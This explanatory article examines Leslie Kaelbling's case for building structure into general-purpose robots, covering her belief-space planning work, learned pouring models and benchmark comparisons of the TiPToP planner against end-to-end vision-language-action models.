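# Leslie Kaelbling on combining learning with reasoning in general-purpose robots

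## Why does Kaelbling think engineers must build structure into a robot?

Leslie Pack Kaelbling is an American roboticist and professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She studies how to program robots that can do many jobs in places their makers have never seen. She earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, with a thesis on reinforcement learning. She taught at Brown University before moving to MIT, and was the founding editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a leading journal.

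Kaelbling thinks engineers have to build part of what they know about the world into a general-purpose robot and leave the rest to learning. Since the 1990s, she has argued that training one large, unstructured learner will not produce such a robot.

The argument relies on a few technical terms. A policy is a rule that maps a robot's observations to its next action. A world model predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. For a robot facing a kettle, a policy might include "if the kettle is full and cold, press the switch", while a world model would predict that pressing the switch of a full kettle yields hot water a few minutes later. A robot with a world model can plan, or reason, by computing at run-time which actions will lead to its goal. In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts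 its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without anyone telling it which action would have been best. End-to-end learning means training one network to turn sensor input, such as camera images, directly into motor commands.

As the terms are used here, learning and reasoning are compatible, since a robot can learn its world model and then plan with it. Kaelbling corrected her interviewer on this twice in Sciascia (2026), *The role of rationality in modern robotics*.

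### How she came to the view

Kaelbling's first job was at SRI International, a research institute in Silicon Valley that was building a new robot. As she told Fridman in *Leslie Kaelbling*, a 2019 podcast episode, she arrived with no background in robotics, control or sensors. Her task was to make the robot drive down the hallways using sonar, which measures distance by echoes. In *Doing for robots what nature did for us*, a talk at MIT, Kaelbling (2020) said she spent weeks changing her program after each crash before the robot got down the hall. But she was the one who had learned how to navigate by sonar. She did not want to be "in that loop ever again" and thought the robot should do the learning.

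So she turned to robot learning, and at first she reinvented reinforcement learning badly, with "pleasure" in place of reward. By 1995 she was trying to apply reinforcement learning to large problems and had lost faith in its simplest version. On a slide from that year, she dismissed the "romantic ideal of a big pile of circuitry" that learns to be intelligent. She thought engineers would have to give the agent a good deal of structure and leave it "many small circumscribed learning problems". In 2020 she showed the slide again and said she still believed it.

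Kaelbling, Littman and Moore made a fuller case in 1996 in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. They wrote that many techniques worked on small problems but very few scaled to larger ones. To solve highly complex problems, they argued, researchers would have to give up *tabula rasa* (blank slate) learning and supply bias, meaning prior assumptions or guidance that narrow what the learner has to discover. Their evidence came from working systems. One robot learned to juggle a stick after about 40 attempts, but its designers had assumed that a linear policy would be enough. A box-pushing robot learned well after its designers split the job into subtasks by hand. A backgammon program that started from almost raw board positions played respectably, and a version with hand-crafted features came close to the best human players. In every robotics and control application they examined,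 the basic algorithm needed extra pre-programmed knowledge. They acknowledged that supplying it took more human effort and made the system less autonomous.

The survey's idea of bias is broader than the structure Kaelbling now defends. It includes breaking a problem into parts and programming reflexes, but also imitation and lessons of increasing difficulty. By the survey's 1996 standard, then, a modern network that learns end to end from human demonstrations is not a blank slate. The survey supports giving the learner help, but it does not show that the help must be a designed architecture.

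Kaelbling ended a 1997 talk at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, with a slide listing three points: algorithms for supervised and reinforcement learning had made major progress, this did not directly yield autonomous agents, and human insight had to complement the algorithms. She closed the 2020 talk with the same slide. She said that progress since 1997 had been enormous and that the other two points still stood. She refined only the third, specifying that the insight should take the form of "algorithmic and structural biases".

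### The program that does best on average

She developed the reasoning behind this view in a lecture that she repeated for years. She gave *Doing for our robots what evolution did for us* (Kaelbling, 2019) at Oxford and a version of it at MIT in 2020. Her 2023 talk in Philadelphia had nearly the same title, *Doing for our robots what nature did for us*.

She asks her listeners to imagine a factory that makes robots. Before a robot ships, the engineers must put some program π in its head. Whatever else π does, it maps the history of the robot's observations and actions to its next action. That makes it a policy in the broadest sense, and it may well learn or plan internally. The engineers should choose the π that performs best in expectation over the places where the robot will work. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, a chapter written with her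 long-standing MIT collaborator, give the quantity to maximise:

Σ P(w) × V(π, w), summed over all possible worlds w

A world w includes the state of a particular place, the robot's objective there and the laws that govern how things change. P(w) is the probability that the robot will face that world, and V(π, w) is the value of running π in it.

An invented example shows how the best program depends on P. Suppose a customer wants a robot for one assembly line, so that a single world has probability 1. A fixed script for that line scores 100, while a flexible program that looks around and works out what to do scores only 80, because looking and computing take time. Now suppose the robot must work in any kitchen. The script scores 100 in the 2 per cent of kitchens it happens to suit and −20 in the rest, where it knocks things over. Its expected score is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × (−20) = −17.6. The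 flexible program scores 60 in nine kitchens out of ten and 10 in the hardest tenth, so its expected score is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55.

A program can have a good average score and still cause a rare disaster. Suppose a reckless program scores 70 in 999 out of 1,000 kitchens but burns down the last house, which scores −10,000. Its average is still 59.93, higher than the flexible program's. When a listener asked about the worst case in 2020, Kaelbling agreed that a more risk-averse measure could replace the expected score, since a robot may not make up for burning down one house by doing very well in another.

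She hopes this framing will end what she calls the religious arguments in AI over whether a robot must learn or must have knowledge built in. Given P and V, there is in some sense a best program, and it contains whatever it needs. Engineers still have to find that program, and she concedes that researchers mostly fight about how to do so, and that the distribution is hard to specify. The formula defines the goal but gives no reason to prefer a designed architecture to one giant network, so her case for structure has to rest on claims about how people can find good programs.

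Kaelbling's test task is to make tea in any kitchen, which she once set a class as homework. She reasons that nearly everyone in the world puts some kind of leaves in hot water, and that a visitor to a strange house could look around and work out how to do it. Woods (2025), in *The Long Horizon of Robotics with MIT CSAIL Professor Leslie Kaelbling*, adds obstacles such as telling tea from spices and coping with an electric kettle or a gas stove. A robot also has to open closed cupboards to see inside them, however good its cameras are. The word "any" makes P very broad, even for a skill that sounds narrow, because the robot must succeed in kitchens where it has never practised.

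### Learning in the factory and in the wild

Kaelbling distinguishes between learning in the factory, before a robot is delivered, and learning in the wild, after delivery. The same reinforcement-learning algorithm can run in both settings, and she thinks researchers usually judge it by the wrong measure in each.

A robot's mistakes in the wild have real consequences, so the right measure of its learning adds up reward from the first moment, including early mistakes. Kaelbling and colleagues had made the same point in 1996, when they called a guarantee of eventual optimal behaviour reassuring but useless in practice. They preferred to measure regret, the expected reward that a robot loses by having to learn instead of behaving optimally from the start. Most households would prefer a robot that breaks two cups and takes a month to learn to make flawless tea over one that breaks forty cups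 and takes a week, even though the second robot reaches its peak sooner.

Kaelbling compares reinforcement learning in the factory to a compiler, software that translates a program from one form into another. Engineers may understand a domain, such as rotating a cube in a robot hand, well enough to write a simulator and still be unable to write the policy. The algorithm turns the simulator into a policy. The important measures are how much computation this takes and how good the resulting policy is. In 2020 she complained that researchers tend to plot performance against the number of interactions with the world, even when the world is a simulator, where a robot can hit walls without doing any damage.

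The factory needs engineers' work as well as computation, because someone has to build the simulator and give it the variety of real homes. In the 2025 chapter, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez weigh that work, including simulations and data collection, along with computation in the factory, performance after delivery and the program's efficiency at run-time. They admit that their approach can be less efficient at run-time, since a robot that plans must compute before it acts.

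### How strong are the premises?

At Oxford, Kaelbling asked who would buy a robot that knew nothing and let it break things while it worked out what to do. Few people would dispute her point, but it only rules out robots that still know nothing when they reach a customer's house. By her own account, most reinforcement-learning research now belongs in the factory, and an engineer can train a large end-to-end network there too.

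History supports Kaelbling's claim that programmers cannot write everything by hand. Very able people failed to write programs that recognise faces until they wrote programs that learned to do it. She told Fridman that this is because people are all experts at seeing but have no introspective access to how they do it. Even when experts explain a decision, she suspects, they often build the explanation afterwards. This is a good argument for learning, but if engineers cannot say how they see or grasp, it is not obvious why anyone should trust them to say how a robot's mind divides into parts. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez answer that people are good at specifying algorithms and the general structure of a domain, but poor at specifying detailed numbers and everyday procedures. That is plausible, though they offer it as a judgement rather than a finding.

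Engineers can also build in regularities of the physical world. Kaelbling told Woods that gravity points down and matter tends to clump together, and that a robot that only has to work in this world can take advantage of such facts. Her favourite precedent is convolution, a network design that applies the same small filter at every position in an image. The design assumes that a cup looks like a cup wherever it appears, but the filter itself is learned. She points out that even researchers who object to built-in knowledge use convolution. She expects a handful of further mechanisms like it, and in 2019 she hoped for "six or ten and not 700". Convolution's success makes her approach credible but doesn't show how many more such mechanisms there are to find. Critics also warned her that building in a wrong assumption makes a robot permanently suboptimal. She accepted this but replied that engineers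 must take the risk, because a completely generic search would take too long.

Her case therefore also depends heavily on how difficult it is to learn without structure, even in the factory. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez point to the variety of objects, the long chains of steps in which early choices constrain later ones, and the many facts that a robot cannot observe. A general policy needs a response to every combination. For example, with ten kinds of tea container, ten kitchen layouts and ten hiding places for the tea, a learner that treats each combination as a new case faces 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cases, while three modules that each handle one factor face 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 in total.

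The saving is real only if the factors can be separated, and the two researchers write that manipulation tasks do not separate easily, because the size of a box affects how to grip it, where to stand and what to move first. The saving also shrinks if a large network discovers the factors by itself. They give no estimate of how much experience an unstructured learner would need, and they grant that learned policies substantially outperform more heavily engineered ones at walking and dexterous handling. Their 2025 chapter is milder than the 1995 slide, where Kaelbling wrote that the big pile of circuitry could not succeed. They now accept that such learning is "possible in principle" but object to the data and computation it would take.

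### The comparison with evolution

The lecture's title refers to what animals have at birth. Kaelbling cites the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who holds that human babies start life with a basic grasp of objects, space and other agents, and she feels "kind of licensed" to give her robots the same. Neuroscience offers some support. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour, and that animals learn fast because their brains are highly structured from the start. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of a spider that can build a web soon after birth. People are not born knowing how to make tea, however, and the comparison supports giving a robot a head start but gives little guidance on what to include.

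Kaelbling said in 2020 that humans are not generally intelligent "in a kind of very fundamental sense"; they are suited to their niche. In the formula's terms, evolution prepared people for one particular P. Robots may need to suit a different one, which is one of her reasons for not simply copying the human design.

But evolution was itself a search, which produced the spider's nervous system through an enormous number of trials. Large-scale training before delivery might play the same part for robots, and the formula has no term for how the engineers arrived at π. The 2025 chapter calls this approach "evolution", and Kaelbling resists it. Engineers would build a simulation that covers the possible worlds, then let a general-purpose algorithm with as little built-in bias as possible find the policy. Richard Sutton recommends something close to this in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". A few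 pages later, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez use the word differently, in what they call a "weak analogy" between evolution and the engineers' own design work.

Her main reply in 2019 was that one could set up an evolutionary process and go to the beach, but she worried that nobody in her Oxford audience would live to see it get anywhere interesting. In her slides *Bridging intelligent robotics and cognitive science*, Kaelbling also observes that nature's solutions can be very hard to understand, and that human engineers need modularity. This second reason applies as long as humans design the system and have to understand its parts. It is weaker against an automatic search whose users care only about the result. She does not reject search in the factory, and at Oxford she proposed using it for meta-learning, in which one algorithm searches for another that will learn quickly after delivery. She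 disagrees with advocates of large-scale training about how much engineers should fix before the search begins.

Kaelbling's objection to the time and cost of the evolutionary route can weaken as costs fall. *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* (Shipps, 2026) describes SceneSmith, a system from her laboratory at MIT in which AI agents generate lifelike kitchens and hotels for simulated robots to practise in. SceneSmith reduces the work of reproducing the world's variety in the factory, which is part of her objection, but how much practice a general policy would need is still unknown. Kaelbling suggested to Sciascia that if each new ability or scenario requires about as much additional data as the ones before it, the robot is not really generalising. By the same measure, a steady fall in the data needed for each new ability would count in favour of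 large-scale training.

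## How do learning and reasoning work together in her robots?

Because a robot can reason with models it has learned, Kaelbling did not accept the question when Sciascia, who interviewed her for the Italian research institute FBK, asked which tasks should go to learning and which to reasoning. She offered two other contrasts instead. Engineers have to decide what to build into a robot and what to let it learn. They also have to decide whether the robot should store its knowledge as a policy or as a world model. Each decision leaves the other open:

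| | Engineers build it in | The robot learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Kaelbling's first program for steering down a hallway by sonar | A network that turns camera images straight into motor commands |
| World model | A hand-written description of what happens when the robot picks up or puts down an object | A model, fitted to trial pours, of when pouring will succeed |

Kaelbling told Fridman that she sees the choice between a policy and a world model as a trade-off between time and memory. A policy may take up more memory but gives an answer quickly, while a compact model needs time to compute one. Someone riding a unicycle can't wait for a long computation, but someone doing algebra can.

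Kaelbling would build in regularities of the physical world and ways of processing information that engineers already understand. Her 2020 list included convolution over space and time, the robot's nature as a jointed body in space, reasoning forwards and backwards with models, and abstraction over objects. For Sciascia she added temporal hierarchy (splitting a long task into stages) and perhaps the most basic physics. She isn't attached to the exact items. The robot would learn the details, especially the models and policies that link sensing to movement, partly before delivery and partly after.

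Her model for this division of labour is convolution, which greatly reduces how many numbers a network has to learn. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, a single 3 × 3 filter has 9 numbers to learn, while a layer with a separate connection from every input pixel to every output pixel would have 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million.

### The robot they programmed by hand

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez spent several years programming a robot themselves to find out which mechanisms were worth building in. *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, their 2013 paper, describes the design and their tests of it on a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms.

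The robot keeps a belief state, an explicit record of its estimates and how uncertain they are. It represents the positions of objects and of its own base as a probability distribution, which it updates after every action and observation. Driving increases the uncertainty about its position because it measures its own travel poorly, and seeing an object reduces that uncertainty. A separate map records which parts of the room the robot has seen, and the motion planner treats unseen space as an obstacle.

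The robot's goals are also stated in terms of its beliefs. It is told to reach a state in which it believes, with probability above 0.95, that the cup is in the cupboard, rather than simply to put the cup there. A robot never has direct access to the truth, so it can only check a goal against its own beliefs. Stating goals this way also gives it a reason to look around. Opening a cupboard to look inside may not bring the cup any closer to its place, but it changes what the robot believes, so it can count as progress.

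An exact planner would prepare a response to everything the robot might observe. If the robot has three possible actions at each step, and each can lead to three observations, a ten-step plan has 9¹⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. In some versions, finding the best plan is even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Some researchers avoid the framework for this reason. Kaelbling, who told Fridman that she likes "doing a very bad job of very big problems", finds this odd, because the problem is just as hard whatever one calls it, and the framework at least makes clear what an engineer is approximating.

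Her approximation is to plan as if the robot could choose the outcome of each action, at a price:

weight = α × cost of the action − log(probability of the outcome)

The constant α sets how much cost matters compared with the chance of success. The planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total weight, which favours low-cost actions and likely outcomes. In her talks, Kaelbling simplifies this to planning for the most likely outcome, but the formula also allows for less likely ones. A planner that considered only the most likely outcome would never choose an action that fails 60 per cent of the time, even though such an action takes only 2.5 attempts on average to succeed. The robot carries out the first step of its plan, observes what happened, updates its beliefs and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits.

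Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez demonstrate this loop with an object that may be in any of three places, A, B or C. The robot's goal is to believe, with probability above 0.95, that the object is at A. When it looks in the right place, it misses the object 20 per cent of the time. When it looks in a wrong place, it wrongly reports the object 10 per cent of the time. One move in five fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives these beliefs for the run they describe:

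| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Looks at A, sees nothing | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Looks at C, sees nothing | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Looks at A, sees nothing | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Looks at B, sees the object | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Moves it from B to A | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Looks at A, sees the object | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first plan was to look at A twice and see the object both times. This plan was over-optimistic but took little effort, and the robot abandoned it after one look. The robot made four plans in all. The last one had to end with a look, because a move that fails one time in five can never by itself raise the robot's belief above 0.95.

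### Planning in layers

A household task may take so many steps that even this simplified planning becomes too slow, so the robot plans in layers. Kaelbling's example is a trip from Boston to San Francisco. At the top level, the traveller plans to get to one airport and then to the other. She plans only the current step in more detail, down to calling an Uber and taking her phone out of her pocket. If no car is available, she has to rethink the ride without replanning the whole trip.

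The method has a risk, because the traveller assumes she will be able to walk through San Francisco airport even though she doesn't yet know her gate or who will be in her way. Kaelbling calls this a "leap of faith". People can sensibly guess how long it takes to cross an airport they have never visited, and Kaelbling wants to know how a robot could acquire the abstract models that allow such guesses.

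The 2013 robot's planner works backwards from the goal. For each step, it computes the set of beliefs from which the rest of the plan should work. The robot continues as long as its current belief is in one of these sets. Otherwise, it goes back up through the layers of its plan until it reaches one that still holds. In one run, the PR2 had to move a box of baking soda to the left side of a table, with a soup can in the way. While preparing to lift the can, it took another look and found that the box was not quite where it had assumed. It dropped its detailed plan for reaching the box but kept its higher-level plan to pick up the box and place it on the left. It then planned a new reach, moved the can and the box, and looked again to check.

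Similar runs took about seven minutes on average, half of it for planning. In a cupboard test, the robot once put the can down where it blocked access to the box and had to move it again. Repeated runs eventually failed, sometimes because the box slipped in the robot's fingers and sometimes because a long detour left the robot so unsure of its position that it hit the furniture. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also concede that planning in layers doesn't help in puzzle-like settings, where many objects leave little room to move.

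In 2020 Kaelbling showed films of the robot pushing a box that was too big to lift and picking up oil bottles to find out which was full. She said that five undergraduates could make a robot do any one of these things better, but a single program did them all. It contained no machine learning, and she and Lozano-Pérez had written most of the code. She called the constant adjustment of the models "not sustainable". She came away with faith in the "bones" of the architecture, which she wanted to keep while the robot learned the models. The films support her claim that the design can work, though they include no comparison with other designs.

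### Learning when a pour will work

Kaelbling then wanted to teach new skills to a robot that could already handle objects. She said it would be ridiculous if a robot learning to pour tea had to relearn how to pick up a teapot. Wang, Garrett and colleagues, including Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, tested the idea on a PR2 in *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020).

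The robot started with a pouring motion that had adjustable settings, and had to learn which settings work for which containers. Six numbers describe the containers: the height, base diameter and top diameter of the cup and of the bowl. Five more describe the pour: two for the cup's starting position, two for the point it rotates around and one for its final tilt. Each trial gets a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if enough of the contents land in the bowl. In simulation, the researchers set that threshold at 90 per cent.

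They fitted the scores by Gaussian process regression. For any pour the robot has not tried, this statistical method gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. During training, the robot tried the pour with the highest value of

−|μ| + 1.96σ

This favours pours that could either succeed or fail and pours the robot knows little about. Suppose one pour has μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, and another has μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.3. Their values are −0.40 and 0.54, so the robot practises the second. When it has a real job to do, it instead chooses a pour with a high ratio of μ to σ. The ratios here are 6 and about 0.17, so it chooses the first.

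Real trials are expensive, so the robot made only 100 training pours, using wooden beads, ten bowls and twelve cups. It chose the first 50 at random and the other 50 by the formula. Scales weighed the result. The existing planner worked out how to fetch the cup and put it back, which left people to clear up spilled beads and swap the containers. The researchers then tested the robot once on each of the 30 pairings of five new bowls with six new cups. For comparison, they also tested models trained only on random pours. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

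| Training pours | Pairings with a workable arm motion | Successful pours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 26 of 30 | 24 |
| 100 random | 25 of 30 | 23 |
| 50 random, 50 chosen by the robot | 28 of 30 | 28 |

The active learner also did better at scooping chickpeas, succeeding in 13 of 15 pairings after 96 training scoops, compared with 11 after 96 random ones. Chance may explain part of the differences, because the tests were small and doubling the number of random pours gave one fewer success. Still, it is impressive that the robot needed so few trials to handle containers it had never used.

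The robot learns a range of good pours because the best one may be impossible in a given situation. Kaelbling's example is a waiter who has to pour wine backhanded because a guest is in the way. The planner receives a stream of varied pours that are likely to work, and it rejects those that the arm cannot reach or that would cause a collision. In one test, a block prevented the robot from grasping the cup, so the robot moved the block first. In another, the cup and the bowl were on opposite sides of the table and neither arm could reach both, so the robot pushed the bowl towards the middle with one arm and poured with the other.

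Nobody had taught the robot either sequence, and this is the kind of generalisation Kaelbling wants. But engineers had supplied the pushing, grasping and placing operations, and the paper gives no success rate for these longer tasks. The robot also had an approximate shape model of every object and a clear view of a single table. It planned from one observation and didn't check the plan while carrying it out. The pouring study therefore adds learning to a planner but leaves out the belief states and constant replanning of the 2013 robot. Wang and colleagues left combining these with learning to further work.

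### Who decides what matters?

The robot learned to pour in only 100 trials, partly because engineers had already chosen the eleven numbers that mattered. Kaelbling called this "slightly distasteful" in 2020. For each new skill, someone would have to decide again what the robot should pay attention to.

Xia, Wang and Kaelbling (2018), in *Learning sparse relational transition models*, had already tried to have an algorithm make part of this decision. Their simulated robot pushes blocks on a cluttered table and has to predict where they will end up. It identifies relevant objects by their relation to the one it is pushing, for example "the object on top of the one I am pushing". Linguists call such a phrase a deictic, or pointing, reference. The algorithm tries the available references one at a time, adds the one that most improves prediction on data it has set aside, and repeats this until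 another reference no longer helps. A neural network then predicts the new positions of the selected objects, and the model leaves all other positions unchanged.

With a stack of three blocks, the algorithm reliably selected the blocks in the stack, and extra blocks elsewhere on the table did not affect its predictions. An ordinary network that took in every object got worse as more blocks were added. Even with 10,000 training examples, it did worse than the structured model did with 1,000. This is direct evidence for Kaelbling's view that the right structure reduces the amount of data needed, although the test suited the structure well because distant blocks did not matter. Engineers still had to make choices, but different ones. Xia and colleagues specified the properties of each block and the four relations the algorithm could use (directly above, anywhere above, directly below and nearest),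 and the algorithm could not invent new relations.

### Learning to reason faster

The robot learns something about the world from pouring and pushing. Kaelbling distinguishes this from learning that adds no new information but makes reasoning faster. Her example is the board game Go, where anyone who knows the rules could in principle compute the best first move, but the computation is far too long for a person. Practice puts what the player already knows into a form that is quicker to use.

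Wang and colleagues tested a modest version of this in simulation. When the planner rejects one pour, it should next try one that differs in a useful way, and the planner learned from its rejections which differences are useful. On a task that involved pouring beside a tap, the share of problems it solved within six seconds rose from 26 to 40 per cent, with wide variation between runs. On a scooping task, the share rose only from 5 to 6 per cent.

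Kaelbling's larger proposal is to "compile" reasoning into policies. She told Sciascia that a robot should have fast policies for routine behaviour and quick reactions, and reserve explicit reasoning for unusual cases. In her expected-performance formula, the routine cases are the worlds with a high probability, P(w), where a faster response raises average performance the most.

Other researchers at MIT tested the first half of this proposal. Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, trained a network to imitate a belief-space planner similar to Kaelbling's. Their simulated agent has to search a building for a hint and then go to the marker the hint indicates. It fails if it hits a wall or chooses a marker before finding the hint. The planner solves practice problems in advance using the simulator, while the network learns to act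 from images and its own history. The network trains on its own run when it succeeds by a route almost as short as the planner's, and on the planner's solution otherwise.

The network succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with at most 5 per cent for reinforcement learning, which had more simulated practice. One of the reinforcement learners found the hint in nearly every run but did not learn to use it. Learning from a planner worked much better here than trial and error, though the researchers had to write the planner's model of the task by hand and trained each system only once. The network was trained in buildings with three to six rooms. It succeeded in 80 per cent of 50 runs with eight rooms, 50 per cent with twelve and 36 per cent with eighteen.

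This decline is a good reason to keep a planner for unusual cases, as Kaelbling suggests, but Christoffersen and colleagues tested the network only on its own. A combined robot would also have to recognise when a case is unusual. The 2013 robot could compare its beliefs with the conditions of its plan, but a network that only outputs the next action has no plan to check. Kaelbling considers it an open question when even a robot that plans should reconsider its choices. She described to Sciascia a robot that has decided to make a sandwich and is looking for bread. It might reconsider if the bread is stale, or if someone has left a tastier lunch in the fridge, but it cannot reconsider every choice all the time.

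## How does a planning robot compare with one trained end to end?

Kaelbling's group tested a newer robot, TiPToP, against a strong end-to-end system, which they did not do with the 2013 robot or the pouring robot. William Shen and Nishanth Kumar built TiPToP with colleagues at MIT, and Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez advised them. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that follows ordinary written instructions to move objects around a table.

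TiPToP's core is a task and motion planner, a program that chooses a sequence of steps together with the grasps, positions and movements that make them physically possible. Most of these planners need detailed models of the objects in advance, but TiPToP gets its information about the scene from large networks that other developers had already trained.

### Serving the crackers

One instruction was "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table held two trays, several similar-looking snacks and a can of Sprite, which stood in front of one of the two packets of peanut butter crackers.

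The robot takes a single stereo picture with a camera on its wrist. One network estimates how far away everything is, and another proposes ways to grasp what it sees. Meanwhile Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that handles images and text, labels the objects and picks out the right packets. It also translates the instruction into a goal that the planner can use:

On(right crackers, right tray) and On(left crackers, left tray)

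TiPToP then wraps the visible points of each object in a convex hull, a solid shape without hollows. The hull is usually a little bigger than the object, which keeps the arm at a safe distance, but it represents a banana as a large oval.

The planner first lists possible sequences of steps without specifying the details. The shortest sequence puts each packet straight onto a tray, while longer ones also move other objects. To work out the details, the planner generates a large batch of candidate grasps, positions and arm postures, then adjusts them in parallel to try to meet every constraint. No candidate works for the shortest sequence, because the can blocks every grasp of the left packet. The planner then finds a longer sequence that works, in which the robot first moves the can elsewhere on the table. Nobody had told it that the can was in the way. The robot carries out the whole plan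 without looking again.

Engineers wrote the part of this world model that describes what picking and placing do. To add whiteboard wiping, they described when wiping is possible and what it achieves, and wrote a controller for the strokes. This took less than a day, and the planner could then combine wiping with picking and placing in a single task.

### How it did against π0.5-DROID

TiPToP was compared with the DROID version of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Such a model is a large network trained to turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. The DROID version had further training on 350 hours of demonstrations on the same standard robot set-up that TiPToP used. It outputs short bursts of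 movement without an explicit plan and keeps checking the camera images, so it can try again when the gripper misses.

Shen and colleagues ran 165 trials of each system in 28 scenes. "Distractor" scenes contain objects that the robot should leave alone. "Semantic" scenes require it to interpret a description such as "the largest toy", and "multi-step" scenes require several actions in a workable order. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, who had not helped to develop TiPToP but are co-authors of the paper, ran 15 of the scenes on their own robot. The designers ran eight on theirs, and an MIT co-author ran five in simulation. In each cell below, TiPToP's successes come first and π0.5-DROID's second:

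| Type of task | All trials | Outside team | Designers | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 22 v 27 of 40 | 3 v 5 of 5 | 5 v 3 of 5 | 14 v 19 of 30 |
| Distractor | 27 v 12 of 45 | 12 v 9 of 25 | 10 v 3 of 10 | 5 v 0 of 10 |
| Semantic | 26 v 10 of 40 | 26 v 10 of 40 | – | – |
| Multi-step | 23 v 6 of 40 | 1 v 3 of 5 | 13 v 3 of 25 | 9 v 0 of 10 |
| Total | 98 v 55 of 165 | 42 v 27 of 75 | 28 v 9 of 40 | 28 v 19 of 50 |

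TiPToP won overall in all three settings, by the widest margin on its designers' own robot. The outside team's result is the most trustworthy, and TiPToP's whole advantage there came from the semantic tasks. On the other seven scenes, it succeeded in 16 of 35 attempts and π0.5-DROID in 17. Gemini's interpretation of the instructions probably explains much of the semantic advantage, since many of these tasks only required moving one object once the robot had identified it. The planner should matter most in multi-step tasks, but nearly all the evidence on those comes from MIT. The outside team ran only one multi-step scene, putting AirPods into a cup, and π0.5-DROID did better at it.

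Each scene had only five or ten trials, so individual results are rough, but some differences are large. TiPToP served the peanut butter crackers in all five trials of a cluttered version of the task, and π0.5-DROID in none. But in simulation, π0.5-DROID put a banana into a bin in nine of ten attempts, while TiPToP failed all ten.

TiPToP was usually no slower than π0.5-DROID, although Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez had conceded that planning can make a robot less efficient at run-time. On the simple cracker task, TiPToP's successful runs averaged 14.9 seconds, including about seven for perception and planning. Those of π0.5-DROID, which often hovered or repeated a grasp, averaged 32.2 seconds. The two systems were equally fast on a task that required moving an obstacle.

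### Tracing the failures

The designers ran another 173 trials to find out why TiPToP fails. It failed 55 times, and they used its logs and visualisations to trace each failure to a part of the system. The TiPToP project page gives the finer breakdown:

| Source of the failure | Failures | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | 20 grasps came from the grasp network, 11 from a simpler fallback method |
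| Object shapes | 13 | The estimated shape was too large or too small |
| Gemini | 6 | It missed an object five times and set a wrong goal once |
| Planner | 5 | Three searches for a movement failed, and two objects shifted in the grip |

A modular design helps engineers see which part to improve first. They can tell from the table that grasping needs work before planning, whereas a failed run of an end-to-end network gives no comparable breakdown. The team can also replace one part and keep the rest. For example, they offer a slower network that reconstructs an object's full shape as an alternative to the convex hull.

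But assigning a failure to one module can hide a fault in how the modules work together. A slipped grasp is counted as a grasping failure, even though the robot could often recover by looking again and retrying. Shen and colleagues call the lack of feedback during execution TiPToP's most important limitation. Kaelbling's 2013 robot checked its beliefs after every action, so TiPToP is a step back in this respect. The team suggests rerunning perception and planning after each object, and adding belief-space planning later.

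A robot that looks only once also needs every relevant object to be at least partly visible at the start, so it cannot find tea in a closed cupboard. *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) describes a different planning robot, which can. In a simulated kitchen, it opens doors and inspects what it finds before it commits to a recipe, and it can stop if an ingredient is missing. It completed more of the recipe than a planner without this step, though the simulation let it recognise every visible object without error.

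### A larger test in simulation

The 28 scenes pit TiPToP against a single opponent. MolmoSpaces, a benchmark of simulated household tasks from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), allows a wider comparison. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), who created it, report a correlation of 0.96 between scores in the simulator and on real robots. Shen and colleagues ran TiPToP on all nine picking and placing tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each:

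| System | Trained on the benchmark's own kind of data? | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Best MolmoBot model | Yes | 60.1% |
| TiPToP | No | 46.1% |
| WALL-OSS-0.5 | No | 41.3% |
| π0.5-DROID | No | 13.6% |

All the others in the table are vision-language-action models. TiPToP beat every other system without special training, but led the best of them by under five points. π0.5-DROID was far behind, so the 98 to 55 result is weak evidence of how TiPToP would do against the strongest end-to-end models. Ai2's *Benchmark Evaluation* guide divides the manipulation tasks into two easier and seven harder ones. Among the systems without special training, WALL-OSS-0.5 came first on both easier tasks and TiPToP on five of the harder ones. When the instruction was to put one object next to another, TiPToP even beat the MolmoBot models, by 38.0 to 28.7 per cent.

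MolmoBot's higher average shows how much suitable training data can help, though it was trained in the same kind of simulation used for the test. TiPToP had a smaller advantage, because the simulator gave it exact depth measurements, whereas on a real table it has to estimate depth. It also did not attempt the benchmark's tasks that involve opening or closing things, which it cannot yet do.

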